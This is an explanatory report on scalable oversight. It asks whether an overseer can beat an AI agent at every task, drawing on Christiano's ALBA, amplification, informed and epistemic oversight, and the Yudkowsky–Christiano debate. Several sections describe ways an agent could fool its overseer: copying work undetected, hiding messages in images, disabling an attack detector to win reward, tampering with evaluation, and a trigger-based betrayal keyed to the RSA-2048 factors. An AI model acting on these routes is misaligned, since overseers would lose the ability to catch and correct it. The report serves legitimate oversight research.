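# Can one overseer be better than an AI agent at every task? General intelligence and the shape of skill profiles

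## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. In the basic arrangement, an overseer judges the work of an agent, the AI system being trained or evaluated. The overseer can be a person, a group or another AI system, and in many designs its verdicts also set the agent's reward. Several plans for training AI safely assume that the overseer is more capable than the agent.

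Taken literally, that assumption covers every task, since an agent could go wrong on any of them. Whether it can hold depends on whether greater intelligence raises all skills together. If it does, an overseer that is somewhat more intelligent than the agent will be better at everything. If each system keeps its own strengths and gaps, an overseer can be well ahead overall and still be worse than the agent at some tasks. The answer may also depend on whether the overseer is a person or another model.

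### How an overseer's judgements train an agent

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method, people compare or rate answers that a model has written. The developer uses these ratings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts the score a person would give. The agent then answers many prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent to make high-scoring answers more likely. With x for the prompt, y for the agent's answer and R for the reward, training searches for the agent's parameters that maximise the expected value of R(x, y). It does this through small, repeated steps of gradient ascent, as EPFL's *ee 628 Lecture 05 Alignment* (2025) explains. Developers can also have an AI system supply the ratings. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), human ratings are expensive and AI ratings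 can be brittle.

R stands for the overseer's opinion of the answer, which is only a proxy for the answer's worth. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) aims for agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions", but training rewards an agent for exploiting any gap between the overseer's opinion and those intentions. Suppose an overseer judges 95 answers in 100 correctly. If the five errors were random, they would mostly add noise. But a bad answer that the overseer mistakes for a good one earns the same reward as a good one, so the agent learns to produce more answers like it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) likewise argues that optimisation concentrates the mistakes of AI agents doing safety research among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. An overseer's accuracy on an ordinary sample of answers therefore overstates its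 accuracy on answers from an agent that has trained against it for a long time.

A more capable overseer is therefore desirable, because it would leave fewer such mistakes to find. Human supervision works well "when the supervisor can reliably judge the model output", according to *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), and a person can no longer do that once the agent works outside their expertise or faster than anyone can read. A developer could stay in control by keeping the agent weak, but a weak agent is less useful. In *Scalable AI control*, Christiano (2017) requires of any solution that the safe version of a system be nearly as efficient as the unsafe one, because otherwise developers will have an incentive to skimp on safety. The overseer therefore has to become more capable as the agent does.

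In 2016 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at UC Berkeley, proposed a way to arrange this, called ALBA. A commenter under a critical forum post, also titled *ALBA*, summarises the proposal as a loop. A human H trains an agent A to take whatever actions get the best immediate feedback from H. Since H defines the feedback, A does not become more effective than H "at anything"; it is just faster. Next, A becomes part of a slower system, A⁺, perhaps with H's help or as many copies that split a problem between them. A⁺ should make better decisions than H or A alone, so it takes H's place and trains the next agent, and the loop repeats. Each overseer therefore has to be ahead of the agent it trains, and "at anything" implies that it must be ahead at every task. Christiano acknowledged in the same thread that an agent somewhere along the chain could be "subhuman in important respects".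 The project page for Christiano's *alba*, code that runs the scheme with mocked-up AI capabilities, describes the system as theoretical and notes "deal-breaking problems". The ideas later took the form of Iterated Distillation and Amplification, which *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* counts among the foundations of Christiano's programme.

### Skill profiles and dominance

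A skill profile is a system's level of performance on each task in a stated set. The table gives invented profiles for an overseer and two agents. Higher scores are better, and the scale has no upper limit.

| | Coding | Mathematics | Contract law | Computer security | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | 80 | 70 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| Agent A | 60 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Agent B | 45 | 40 | 35 | 80 | 50 |

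The overseer beats Agent A on all four tasks, so it dominates Agent A. One party dominates another on a set of tasks if it is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. In symbols, the overseer O dominates the agent A on a set of tasks T if s_O(t) ≥ s_A(t) for every t in T, with a strict inequality for at least one t, where s is the score. Agent B has the same average score as Agent A, 20 points below the overseer's, but the overseer does not dominate Agent B because Agent B is better at computer security.

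Agent B does not dominate the overseer either. Dominance yields only a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked because each member is better at something. An average ranks every pair by letting a high score in one column offset a low score in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) shows how much this can hide. It rescored OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, on ten cognitive domains. The plain average was 58%, while a measure that gives strong domains less power to make up for weak ones was 24%.

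Dominance needs no common unit because it compares two scores only within the same task, but it depends on how the tasks are divided. If "computer security" is split into finding flaws, repairing them and writing up the repair, Agent A might be better than the overseer at one of the three, and the overseer would no longer dominate as it does in the table. A safety plan that needs an overseer to be better at everything isn't limited to the finite list of tasks that a test can cover. Scores also depend on the time and help each side gets. ALBA's overseer is better partly because it uses more time and resources, so the fair comparison is between A⁺ with plenty of time and an agent with very little.

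One dispute about Christiano's work is whether "more capable" should mean a higher total or a win on every task. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* calls it "highly misleading" to treat power as one-dimensional, since people who know a great deal can be influential while owning little. Christiano replied that he did not rely on a single dimension. He used a notion of total influence, the outcome of competition and bargaining, and by winning a fight he meant winning all possible fights, including science, economic competition, persuasion and war. His reply contains two standards that can give different answers. Total influence is a single quantity that ranks any two parties, while dominance means winning every possible contest. An overseer could have far more total influence than Agent B and still be unable to tell whether Agent B's security work is sound.

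A group can sometimes dominate an agent even when none of its members does. If the overseer in the table is joined by a specialist who scores 90 on computer security and poorly on the rest, and each task goes to whichever of them is better at it, the pair outscores Agent B on every task. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) starts from the situation where no single human expert can verify all of a system's work, so the work has to be divided this way.

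### Doing a task, judging it, and knowing what the agent knows

The table records how well each party does the tasks, but an overseer's job is to judge another party's attempts. A party can be good at either of these without being good at the other.

Agent B, for example, scores higher than the overseer in computer security. If the assignment is to break into a test machine, the overseer can check whether the break-in worked, so its lower score hardly matters. But there is no such check when the assignment is to list every flaw in a program, and an overseer who would have missed many of the flaws cannot tell whether the list is complete. Much of scalable oversight tries to turn assignments like this second one into something a weaker party can handle. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and the judge assesses their arguments instead of the task itself. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*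 (2026) describes the evidence for this as mainly theoretical so far. The method in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* requires even less of the weaker party. A weak model only criticises an answer, without labelling or grading it. The reasoning is that a user who does not know the full solution can often still give feedback that helps a stronger model revise. The paper reports that the strong model improved both when it used the criticism right away and when it trained on it.

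Being better at the task does not guarantee good judgement either. An overseer who writes better code than Agent A may still approve the agent's faulty program, because spotting one bad line in a thousand takes patience and suspicion more than skill at writing code. Training against that overseer will tend to produce faults where the overseer does not look.

The answer also depends on what each party knows. Suppose an agent recommends a supplier after reading ten thousand pages of company filings, one of which reveals that the supplier is close to bankruptcy. An overseer who hasn't seen that page will approve the recommendation, even if the overseer is the better accountant and the better judge of recommendations in general. Arbital's *Informed oversight* formalises the problem with a strong agent B, which has a utility function U and rewards a weaker agent A for an output y by the amount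 B(y). B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A if, roughly, A cannot foresee any error in it. In that case, maximising the reward is, from A's standpoint, the same as maximising U(y). According to the entry, this is hard to achieve even when B is smarter than A. Taylor et al. (2016), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed a related open problem, how to train agents whose actions "intelligent overseers" could meaningfully assess, so they did not expect intelligence alone to solve it.

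One of Christiano's examples, from the comments under *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, distinguishes these abilities. He imagines relying on a toaster whose engineer is "less capable than I am in every respect", and adds that he watched the engineer design and build it. Christiano's greater capability in every respect is dominance at doing. Watching the engineer is a separate condition, and without it a less capable engineer could still have hidden something in the toaster. Christiano later called the knowledge condition epistemic dominance, which holds when, from a given viewpoint, one should always trust one set of beliefs over another.

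### Flat and specialised profiles need a reference

A flat profile is above or below a stated reference by about the same amount on every task. A specialised profile is far above the reference on some tasks and near or below it on others. Neither term has a meaning without the reference. Agent A's raw scores look uneven, running from 40 to 60, but its profile is flat relative to the overseer because it scores 20 points lower on every task.

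To compare the models with people, suppose a typical professional scores 30 on coding, 80 on mathematics, 50 on contract law and 40 on computer security. Agent A is then 30 points ahead on coding, 30 behind on mathematics and level on the other two. The overseer, if it is also an AI model, is 50 ahead on coding, 10 behind on mathematics and 20 ahead on the other two. Both models are uneven relative to the professional, but in the same way, so the unevenness cancels when they are compared with each other. The overseer dominates Agent A, with a 20-point lead on every task. The professional has the same average as Agent A, 50, and does not dominate it. Evidence that AI models are uneven relative to people therefore bears directly on human overseers. When one model oversees another, the relevant measure is the difference between the two models' profiles.

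Unevenness in skill is commonly called jaggedness, a term that usually implies a comparison with humans. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) defines it as pronounced strengths and weaknesses "relative to humans". Other work measures it without comparing models to people. *GENSTRAT* (2026), a study of language models on 50 strategic games, takes a model's strength in each game, subtracts the model's own mean over all games, and divides by the spread of payoffs when both players move at random. It divides by this spread because a point in one game need not be worth a point in another. Any claim of flatness has to solve this problem, but a claim of dominance does not. After removing sampling noise and any smooth trend across types of game, *GENSTRAT* puts the remaining jaggedness of deepseek-v3.1 at 0.05, close to none. That model could still be better than people at some of the games and worse at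 others.

The Arena Leaderboard uses other models as the reference. People vote on which of two models gave the better answer, and the leaderboard turns the votes into Elo ratings, a strength score borrowed from chess. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) reports that the top models of four companies were within 25 points of one another in March 2026. Because each model gets a single number, models with similar ratings could have identical skill profiles or very different ones.

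The shape of a skill profile is also distinct from its level. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) gives the example of a system whose scores of 80, 75, 70 and 85 all fall by half. The old and new profiles are perfectly correlated, but the original system dominates the weakened one. If the scores had instead moved up or down by a point or two, the correlation would have been nearly as high, but neither version would necessarily have dominated the other. To be better at every task, an overseer whose profile resembles the agent's therefore still needs a lead in level large enough to cover the remaining differences in shape.

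An overseer's own gaps also matter because they may be hard to find. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes AI performance as "pockets" of competence and "holes" of error, and points out that a model can be very good on average and still hard to use if nobody can tell where the holes are. The overseer in the table is weak at security, but a designer who knew only its average of 70 would have no reason to bring in the specialist.

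### One overtaking date or many

The shape of skill profiles also determines what form a forecast about oversight should take. If the overseer's scores in the table stay fixed while each agent gains 10 points a year on every task, Agent A catches up on all four tasks at once, after two years. Until then the overseer dominates Agent A, and soon afterwards the reverse is true. So with flat profiles, the question "when will AI overtake its overseer?" has a single answer.

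Agent B has no single date on which it overtakes the overseer at everything. It passed the overseer at computer security two years ago, and will draw level in mathematics in three years and in coding and contract law in three and a half. For the five and a half years between the first and last of these dates, neither dominates the other. A plan that requires the overseer to be better at everything fails at the start of that period. Agent B's average was then 30 against the overseer's 70, and a forecast based on averages would have put the overseer's lead at four more years. The overseer will have nothing left to contribute at the end of the period.

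The order of the dates can matter as much as their spread. The forum post *ordering capability thresholds* considers the orders in which an improving AI might reach various thresholds, including the ability to carry out a particular alignment plan and the ability to gain a decisive strategic advantage. People still have time to test the plan if the AI can carry it out before it can gain the advantage, but if the advantage comes first, the outcome may already be fixed. For an overseer, losing its lead in computer security could be more serious than losing it in contract law, because the agent might learn to tamper with the evaluation itself.

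The faster an agent improves, the less time passes between overtaking its overseer on the first task and on the last. With the same gaps but a gain of 30 points a year, that time shrinks from five and a half years to 22 months for Agent B. Scores on real tests sometimes rise at about that pace. Stanford HAI reports that frontier models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI and to favour human experts. Those points can't be converted into points in an invented table, but in both cases the time between the first overtaking and the last depends on how uneven the profiles are and how fast the agent improves relative to its overseer. An AI overseer may be improving too.

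## What theory says an overseer must be able to do

Christiano's proposals rely on an overseer that improves along with the agent. ALBA produces one by turning each trained agent A into a slower, better system A⁺, which trains the next agent. From 2016 onwards, Christiano tried to work out what that overseer would need. He first ranked AI systems by how happy people would be with their behaviour, and later arrived at a condition on what the overseer knows.

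### Ordering and amplifying policies

Christiano wanted a way to define good behaviour for powerful AI without writing down a goal, because a simple goal such as winning a game leaves out most of what people care about. An AI that imitates people gets no better than people, and one that takes whatever actions look good to people is limited by their judgement. His proposal starts from a policy, which is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. Every trained agent has one, and so does a person working under fixed conditions. He proposed to define a step that turns any policy into a better one, which he calls capability amplification, and then to repeat it.

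Christiano gives "better" a specific meaning, writing A ⪰ B if, in every situation that people consider realistic, they would be no less happy with A's behaviour than with B's. This resembles dominance, because A cannot make up for a loss in one situation with a gain in another, and the result is again a partial order. But the ordering covers only situations people expect to meet, and it measures their satisfaction, which depends on an agent's aims as well as its skill, so a brilliant agent that lies about its results could rank below a mediocre one that reports them honestly.

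In Christiano's example of amplification, a policy A answers simple questions but does not know whether table salt or sugar is more soluble in water. A person asks A how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water, then how much sugar does. A answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, and the person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. The person and A together form A⁺, which can answer a question that A could not. For the general case, he suggests giving A⁺ one day and using a policy A that runs in one second. A⁺ can also start many copies of A, let them question one another and give them a shared memory. This takes a lot of computing power, but A⁺ is needed only to train the next agent, which runs quickly.

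Without amplification, the overseer's understanding would limit the agent's. Many actions have effects that appear only years later, too late to use in training, so the overseer has to predict them when it sets the reward. An agent trained on a person's predictions learns to act on that person's view of the long term, including any mistakes in it.

### Reachability and obstructions

Christiano calls a policy C reachable from A if A⁺ ⪰ C, or if C is reachable from some policy B that is itself reachable from A. The natural starting point is the empty policy ∅, which does nothing. Its amplification, ∅⁺, is whatever people can build from scratch in the time allowed. Ideally, every policy would be reachable from ∅.

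One informal version of this definition required only that each policy in the chain be "no better than" the amplification of the one before. A reader pointed out that this is a different condition if the ordering is partial. In the invented profiles from the previous section, Agent B does not dominate the overseer, so it counts as no better, and the informal version would let this overseer train it. Christiano's definition requires the overseer to be at least as good as Agent B at every task, so a higher average is not enough. Agent B is better at computer security, so this overseer does not qualify.

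An obstruction is a division of all policies into a lower set 𝓛 and a higher set 𝓗, such that nobody can amplify a policy in 𝓛 into one at least as good as any policy in 𝓗. If some policy is unreachable, an obstruction exists. A single skill is enough to create one. Suppose a method of amplification never raises a system's score for finding security flaws above 60. Then every policy that scores above 60 belongs to 𝓗, however much the method improves other skills.

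Christiano gives an example in which the obstacle is information. Suppose one person's brain encodes a random function f. Someone dictates a string of zeros and ones to this person at one digit per second, and the person replies with f's value for that string, either 0 or 1. Because f is random, the only way to find its value for a given string is to ask. If the amplification procedure lasts N seconds, the person can hear at most N digits. Let 𝓛 contain every policy that one could build with access to f on strings of up to N digits. Amplifying a policy in 𝓛 allows more questions, but each is still at most N digits long, so the result is also in 𝓛. Neither more rounds of amplification nor more computing power can produce a policy with access to f on longer strings.

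How much this matters depends on what information is inaccessible. Christiano's main candidate was human values, since learning what someone values may take long reflection or even neuroscience, and so more than a day. He did not think this obstruction was important, because an agent with only a basic grasp of human preferences could keep up with its competitors and remain under human control until it learned more. In the meantime, it would have to be very cautious or risk doing terrible things. The same kind of gap could matter more for an overseer that cannot access what the agent has read.

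### Why a more capable overseer can still misjudge

Christiano's informed oversight problem assumes an overseer that is strictly more powerful and better informed than any policy the agent could learn, which is what amplification was meant to provide. The overseer's judgement can still fail, because the quality of an answer may depend on how the agent arrived at it, and the overseer sees only the answer.

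His standard example is original work. The Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah's digest of AI safety research, describes an agent that is asked to write new fiction but copies from an existing book. The overseer may be the better writer but be unable to search every book for the source, while the agent needs to know only the one it copied. An overseer can therefore know more than the agent in general without knowing which fact matters in a particular case.

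The same thing can happen when neither side has private documents. In an example from Arbital, an agent solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and submits some of the squares. The overseer wants to reward the submission only if those squares belong to a complete solution. It can solve the puzzle too, but most of its solutions differ from the agent's, so finding them does not show whether the submitted squares are correct. In a second example, the overseer wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. If it cannot detect the messages, it has to give pictures with and without them the same score, and the agent has no incentive to leave them out.

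A comment under the entry explains why the second example is harder. The agent that solved the Sudoku can prove it by showing the remaining squares, and a developer can easily reward it for doing so. There is no short proof that a picture contains no hidden message. Revealing a message would prove that the picture contains one, but the agent that hid it has no reason to do that. Most real work has points for and against it, so an overseer needs some way to draw out the points against.

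In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano discusses what an overseer loses by rejecting whatever it does not understand. He imagines an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an inscrutable argument about physics. Someone who refuses to approve such designs is "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do", while a competitor who approves them gets the benefit.

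The overseer could also approve the kinds of action that have worked before, but then it would reward whatever appears to have worked. Suppose an agent defends a computer network and earns a reward whenever its overseer sees no sign of an attack. Disabling the attack detector would earn the same reward as stopping the attacks, and may be easier.

In these cases the overseer cannot see the agent's reasoning. If it could see that the agent had copied a passage or disabled the detector on purpose, it could make use of its superior ability. It could also concentrate on the one trick the agent was considering, instead of guarding against every possible trick. Seeing the agent's reasoning is straightforward when the agent looks things up, because the overseer can check what it looked at. It is much harder when training has stored the relevant facts in the agent's weights, the numbers that determine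 a neural network's behaviour. Arbital's entry adds that the overseer would have to understand something about how the agent's mind works, and that a more general solution would be preferable.

Thorough inspection also costs money. Christiano calculates that if judging an action costs ten times as much as producing one, the overseer must judge fewer than one action in ten to keep oversight from becoming the main expense of training. The agent has to use those judgments to learn how the overseer would have judged the rest.

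### When the agent thinks for itself

An overseer built by amplification is more capable than the agent because it has extra time, copies and tools, but the agent may eventually have these too. Christiano discussed this problem under the name "adequate oversight". An agent that can take notes, work for hours and start copies of itself can amplify its own policy in the same way the developer did to build A⁺.

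Suppose an overseer spends an hour on each answer that an agent produces in one second. The extra time lets it consider far more than the agent did, which gives it a real lead. The developer then gives the agent a month-long project. By the end, the agent has read, tested and concluded things that played no part in its one-second answers. The overseer is still ahead of the agent as it was at the start of the month, but it now has to judge an agent that can draw on a month of its own thought. An hour is no longer enough, and a comparison of their abilities made at the start is weak evidence of who is ahead now.

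The agent's methods may change too. Christiano expects an agent to start with strategies that worked in training. Later it may use what it has learned about reasoning to pick new strategies and adopt them with very little testing or none, so the overseer has no track record for them.

Christiano suggested that the overseer can keep up by following the agent's reasons. Suppose a reasoning process f designs a new process g. People trust g because they trust f, and f had grounds for expecting g to work. An overseer that knows everything f knows also has those grounds, and can build on them when it takes on g as its next problem. Christiano was tentatively optimistic about this case. He worried more about methods that work well in practice even though nobody, including the agent, has an argument for why they work.

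If he is right, a fixed lead in ability is of little use by itself. The overseer has to follow each step by which the agent becomes more capable, which it can only do by learning what the agent learns along the way.

### Epistemic dominance

Christiano therefore looked for a condition on knowledge. No overseer can meet the obvious one, which is to have more accurate beliefs than the agent about every quantity.

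A better-informed person can give a less accurate estimate. For example, a die shows a four, and two people who cannot see it each estimate the chance of a six. The first knows nothing about the roll and says one in six. The second knows that the number is greater than three and correctly says one in three, which is further from the truth because the die does not show a six. Over a large enough set of questions, this is practically certain to happen at least once, even to a perfect reasoner who learns only true facts. Luck has a similar effect. The Alignment Newsletter notes that one program could always assert that P = NP, a famous unsolved claim in mathematics, and another could always deny it. One of them is right, but only by luck, so nobody should want an overseer to compete with it.

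So Christiano asks whose beliefs an onlooker should trust. In his definition, one set of beliefs E₁ dominates another set E₂, from the viewpoint of a third set E, if the following holds for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ:

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

Each E is a set of expectations, meaning a best estimate for every quantity. E₁ contains the overseer's estimates, E₂ the agent's, and E those of the person deciding whether to rely on the overseer. X can be any quantity, such as the number of flaws in a program, as long as it stays within fixed limits. Φ is a piece of information about what the overseer and the agent believe, and the vertical bar means "given that". "Nice" excludes properties that are too complicated or would lead to paradoxes of self-reference. Roughly, Φ may depend on only a finite number of the estimates. The left side is the person's best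 estimate of X after learning Φ, and it must equal the right side, which is what the person then expects the overseer's estimate of X to be.

Suppose Φ is the property that the overseer estimates about 2 flaws in the program and the agent about 40. The right side is then about 2, so the person must also expect about 2. If hearing the agent's estimate would move the person to 10, the person thinks the agent has noticed something the overseer missed, and the overseer does not dominate. Since Φ can be any nice property, the test covers every such way the agent's beliefs could add to the overseer's. In the die example, an onlooker who knows how the second person got the information would adopt that person's estimate on every question about the roll, so the second person dominates the first despite being less accurate about the six.

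The overseer and Agent B from the earlier table fail this test if each works alone. Anyone who knows that Agent B scores 80 on computer security and the overseer 60 would take it seriously when Agent B reports 40 flaws. But the overseer could pass without getting better at finding flaws, if it had a reliable way to learn what Agent B had found. Dominance at doing would require the overseer to score at least 80, while epistemic dominance requires it to take in whatever Agent B knows and weigh it properly. Christiano makes a similar point about linear regression, the standard method for fitting a straight line to data. The method probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, although the user would find it much harder to work out a good line by hand.

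The definition depends on a viewpoint because Christiano had no neutral way to define justified belief or to say that one set of beliefs is better than another. This limits what the definition can guarantee. If Alice judges a debate, Christiano can regard the debate as dominant only if he thinks Alice knows everything he knows. The engineers who build a system might be entitled to trust its overseer while its users, who have different beliefs, are not. Christiano found this acceptable for his purpose. We worry about an agent's plan to trick its overseer because we expect the plan to succeed, and we do not expect that if the overseer dominates the agent from our viewpoint.

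That defence depends on how good the viewpoint is. The Alignment Newsletter observes that the definition allows an overseer whose arguments are convincing but invalid, because we would still trust it. As the previous section explained, training searches for mistakes of this kind. Christiano accepted that one of a large number of programs may happen to fool the overseer, so he applied the condition to the whole process that selects the program.

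### An overseer that grows with the agent

No fixed overseer can epistemically dominate every computation, because some computation will always have more sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore defines a family of overseers, written A[C], with a different member for each computation C that needs judging. The family is universal if A[C] epistemically dominates C for every C. He hoped that A[C] would need to be only slightly more powerful than C. A universal Turing machine can run any other machine's program with a modest slowdown, and he wanted the overhead of understanding a computation to be equally modest.

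In an idealised form, the overseer depends only on C's complexity. Christiano hoped, for example, that a debate between perfect debaters would dominate any fast computation whose complexity corresponds to a debate one round shorter. A harder computation would need a longer debate. In the practical form, the overseer can also use C itself as a hint. If C is a neural network, the overseer might share C's weights or examine its activity throughout training.

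To compare the overseer's beliefs with the agent's, we need a way to decide what each believes. Christiano treats the overseer's answers to questions as its beliefs. The agent may hide what it believes, so the overseer's beliefs have to be better than every set of beliefs that any reasonable method would ascribe to the agent. For example, one reasonable method infers a chess program's beliefs about a position from its moves. A method is unreasonable if it does the hard reasoning itself and credits the agent with the result. The Alignment Newsletter gives the example of a program that answers yes to every question, which doesn't mean that it believes Fermat's Last Theorem.

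Christiano considers how an overseer might match a program that other software found by trial and error. Suppose the program predicts poker players' actions using the rule that Bob's eyes twitch more often when he is lying. An overseer with access to the training data can check that the rule explains past games, conclude that it is probably true, and draw the same inferences from it. If the program contains a detailed physical simulation, the overseer also has to work out which parts of the simulation correspond to people and what those people are doing. The hardest case is a program that reasons in ways that have no human counterpart. The overseer would then have to interpret the program's internal quantities and show that this interpretation explains the program's success. Christiano calls his discussion of this last case speculative, and it does not prove that a universal overseer exists.

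If such an overseer did exist, the informed oversight problem would largely go away. The Alignment Newsletter outlines the argument. Let U(a) be the true value of an action a, and let the overseer's reward be its own estimate of U(a). If an agent that always prefers the higher reward chooses a₁ over a₂, the overseer must estimate a₁ to be at least as valuable as a₂. Since we trust the overseer's estimates over the agent's and our own, we must agree that the agent chose well. Shah considers this the most convincing use of universality. In his example of the copied book, an overseer that knows what the agent knows also knows about the copying.

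The argument assumes that the agent will keep choosing whatever would earn the higher reward in new situations, but it might not. The newsletter describes an agent that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. The factors never come up in training, so the agent behaves perfectly during training. A universal overseer knows everything the agent currently knows, but such an agent doesn't really know that it will one day turn against its developers. Christiano proposes handling this with a separate search for situations in which the agent would behave unacceptably, using tools for examining its internals.

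Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, found a related gap. An agent that looks for chances to betray its overseer has beliefs that the overseer can detect. But training might compress the results of that search into something like a table of responses, which nobody would describe as having beliefs. He concluded that the overseer has to dominate the whole training process, not just the finished agent, and training is a much larger computation.

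### Whether many weaker agents can match a stronger one

The overseer in Christiano's scheme is a collection of weaker agents, so the plan works only if such a collection can understand what a stronger agent understands. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted this in a long critique, and Christiano replied point by point.

Christiano had already described a case he considered hard. Under some simple assumptions, the results of repeatedly amplifying the empty policy approach a limit, Ω, which behaves like an enormous tree of people who each work for a short time and pass questions to one another. Suppose this group has to write a very good textbook on general relativity, each member works for one day, and none has ever encountered calculus. A day may be too short for anyone to learn the theory, so the understanding would have to be spread over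 many people, who would still have to write individual sentences that explain the subject correctly.

Yudkowsky's example was Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks. He imagined agents that each live for one day, start with arithmetic and can reach algebra by the evening. He could not see how any number of them would invent the technique, except by carrying out the steps of some more intelligent program that none of them understood. He also considered people with an IQ of 90 who each live for a day, and was not sure they would ever invent the wheel. He thought a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano could do well, but Christiano's scheme allowed each simulated person only a day, because longer working periods would yield too few examples to train on.

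Christiano replied that they should settle this by experiment, though not with Hessian-free optimisation itself, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time. He thought groups of limited agents could do things that seemed to him even harder. He believed the two of them disagreed about how far intellectual work can be broken into small pieces, and he hoped to find simple tasks on which they would predict different outcomes.

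Yudkowsky also objected that, even if the group succeeds, its members' good intentions have no influence on it when it is a large organisation and none of them understands what it is doing. The same problem arises in Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules. The person cannot use the room to order the food they like, because they don't understand the replies. Yudkowsky also expected that a group clever enough to outthink its members would learn to manipulate them into approving its actions.

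Christiano agreed that good parts do not guarantee a good whole. He argued that dangerous behaviour comes from particular kinds of optimisation, and that one could start with weak agents that do no such optimisation and combine them in ways that add ability without introducing it. He accepted that amplification fails if this cannot be done. Nobody in the exchange offered a general test for whether a combination has introduced dangerous optimisation.

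Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about whether extra thinking time always helps. Yudkowsky described a Go-playing network whose moves improve somewhat when it runs for longer, then stop improving. Repeatedly training a new network to imitate the slow version of the last one would not produce ever stronger play, because the process has no outside check on which moves win. DeepMind's AlphaGo had such a check, since every game ends in a win or a loss. Christiano conceded that amplification can do no better than a person with unlimited time to think. He did not consider this a serious limit, because he expected people, even those with only a short time each, to converge eventually on good enough answers.

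If Christiano is wrong about that for even one kind of question, an amplified overseer would improve on those questions up to some level and then stop. An agent that learned from experience could surpass the overseer on them while remaining behind on everything else.

Yudkowsky also argued that the agent might have to be more capable than its overseer from the outset. As he understood it, the scheme relied on AI systems that imitate people exactly, and imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. It takes less skill to beat Shūsaku, a celebrated nineteenth-century Go player, than to play so much like him that a scholar cannot tell the difference. A person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. A system that could imitate a person exactly would need all of that person's abilities in addition to its own, and would probably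 be smarter than anyone alive.

Christiano agreed, and said he did not rely on perfect imitation. His agents could be imperfect copies that made many mistakes, as long as a smarter overseer with insight into their reasoning could recognise harmful behaviour. He expected to get that overseer by amplifying the previous agent, and said that if informed oversight proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. He also told Yudkowsky, who had understood one version of the plan to require a million separate predictors, that even a tenfold slowdown would make the approach almost hopeless.

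## How the chance of dominance depends on a general factor

Christiano's definition of reachability requires an overseer that is at least as good as the next agent at every task. A large overall lead makes this more likely, but how much more depends on the general factor, a single dimension of ability that contributes to every skill. The model below illustrates this dependence. It is original to this report, and its numbers come from its assumptions, not from measurements of any real system.

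### One general ability and many specific skills

In the model, a system's skill at a task is the sum of a general part, which is the same for every task, and a specific part, which is drawn independently for each task from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. Skill is measured in units of the standard deviation of the general part across all systems. The variance of skill at any task is then 1 + s², so the general factor's share of the variance is r = 1/(1 + s²). This r is also the correlation between skills at any two tasks.

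Suppose the overseer leads the agent by D in general ability. Its lead on a single task is D plus the difference between their specific parts. The two parts are independent, so their variances add and the lead has a standard deviation of s√2. The overseer wins the task if its lead is positive, which has probability Φ(D/(s√2)), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The specific parts are also independent across tasks, so the chance of winning all n tasks is [Φ(D/(s√2))]ⁿ.

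For example, suppose r is 0.50 and the overseer leads the agent by two standard deviations in general ability. If the agent is average, the overseer ranks above about 98% of systems in general ability. With r at 0.50, s is 1 and the gap's standard deviation is 1.41, so the overseer wins a single task with probability Φ(2/1.41) = Φ(1.41) = 0.921. It wins all of 10 tasks with probability 0.921¹⁰ = 0.44, and all of 100 with probability 0.0003. The other rows keep the same lead and change only r.

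| General factor's share, r | s | Chance of winning one task | All of 10 tasks | All of 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.921 | 0.44 | 0.0003 |
| 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.970 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.99999 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |

At r = 0.50 the overseer is better at about 92 tasks in 100, but is almost never better at all of them. The values of r in the table are plausible, since *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a share of 90% for 19 language models and gives 40–60% as typical for people.

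The chance of dominance depends on D divided by s, so a high r does not guarantee it. A population that runs from tiny models to the largest ones has a wide spread of general ability, which raises r but also makes one standard deviation a bigger unit. Two good models from that population may therefore be much less than two units apart. With r at 0.90 and a lead of half a unit, the chance of winning all 10 tasks is 0.21, lower than in the top row of the table.

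A developer also cannot secure dominance by choosing the candidate that does best on one test. According to simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the best of 100 candidates at one skill has an even chance of also being the best at a second only if the two skills correlate at about 0.91. The top candidate at the first skill will usually be well above average at the second, but another candidate will often be better.

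### The smallest gap decides

The overseer dominates the agent only if its smallest gap is not negative. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives the expected distance between the largest and smallest of n draws from a standard normal distribution as 3.078 for 10 draws and 5.015 for 100. Because the distribution is symmetric, the smallest draw is on average half that distance below the mean. The expected smallest gap is therefore below D by 1.54 standard deviations of the gap for 10 tasks and by 2.51 for 100.

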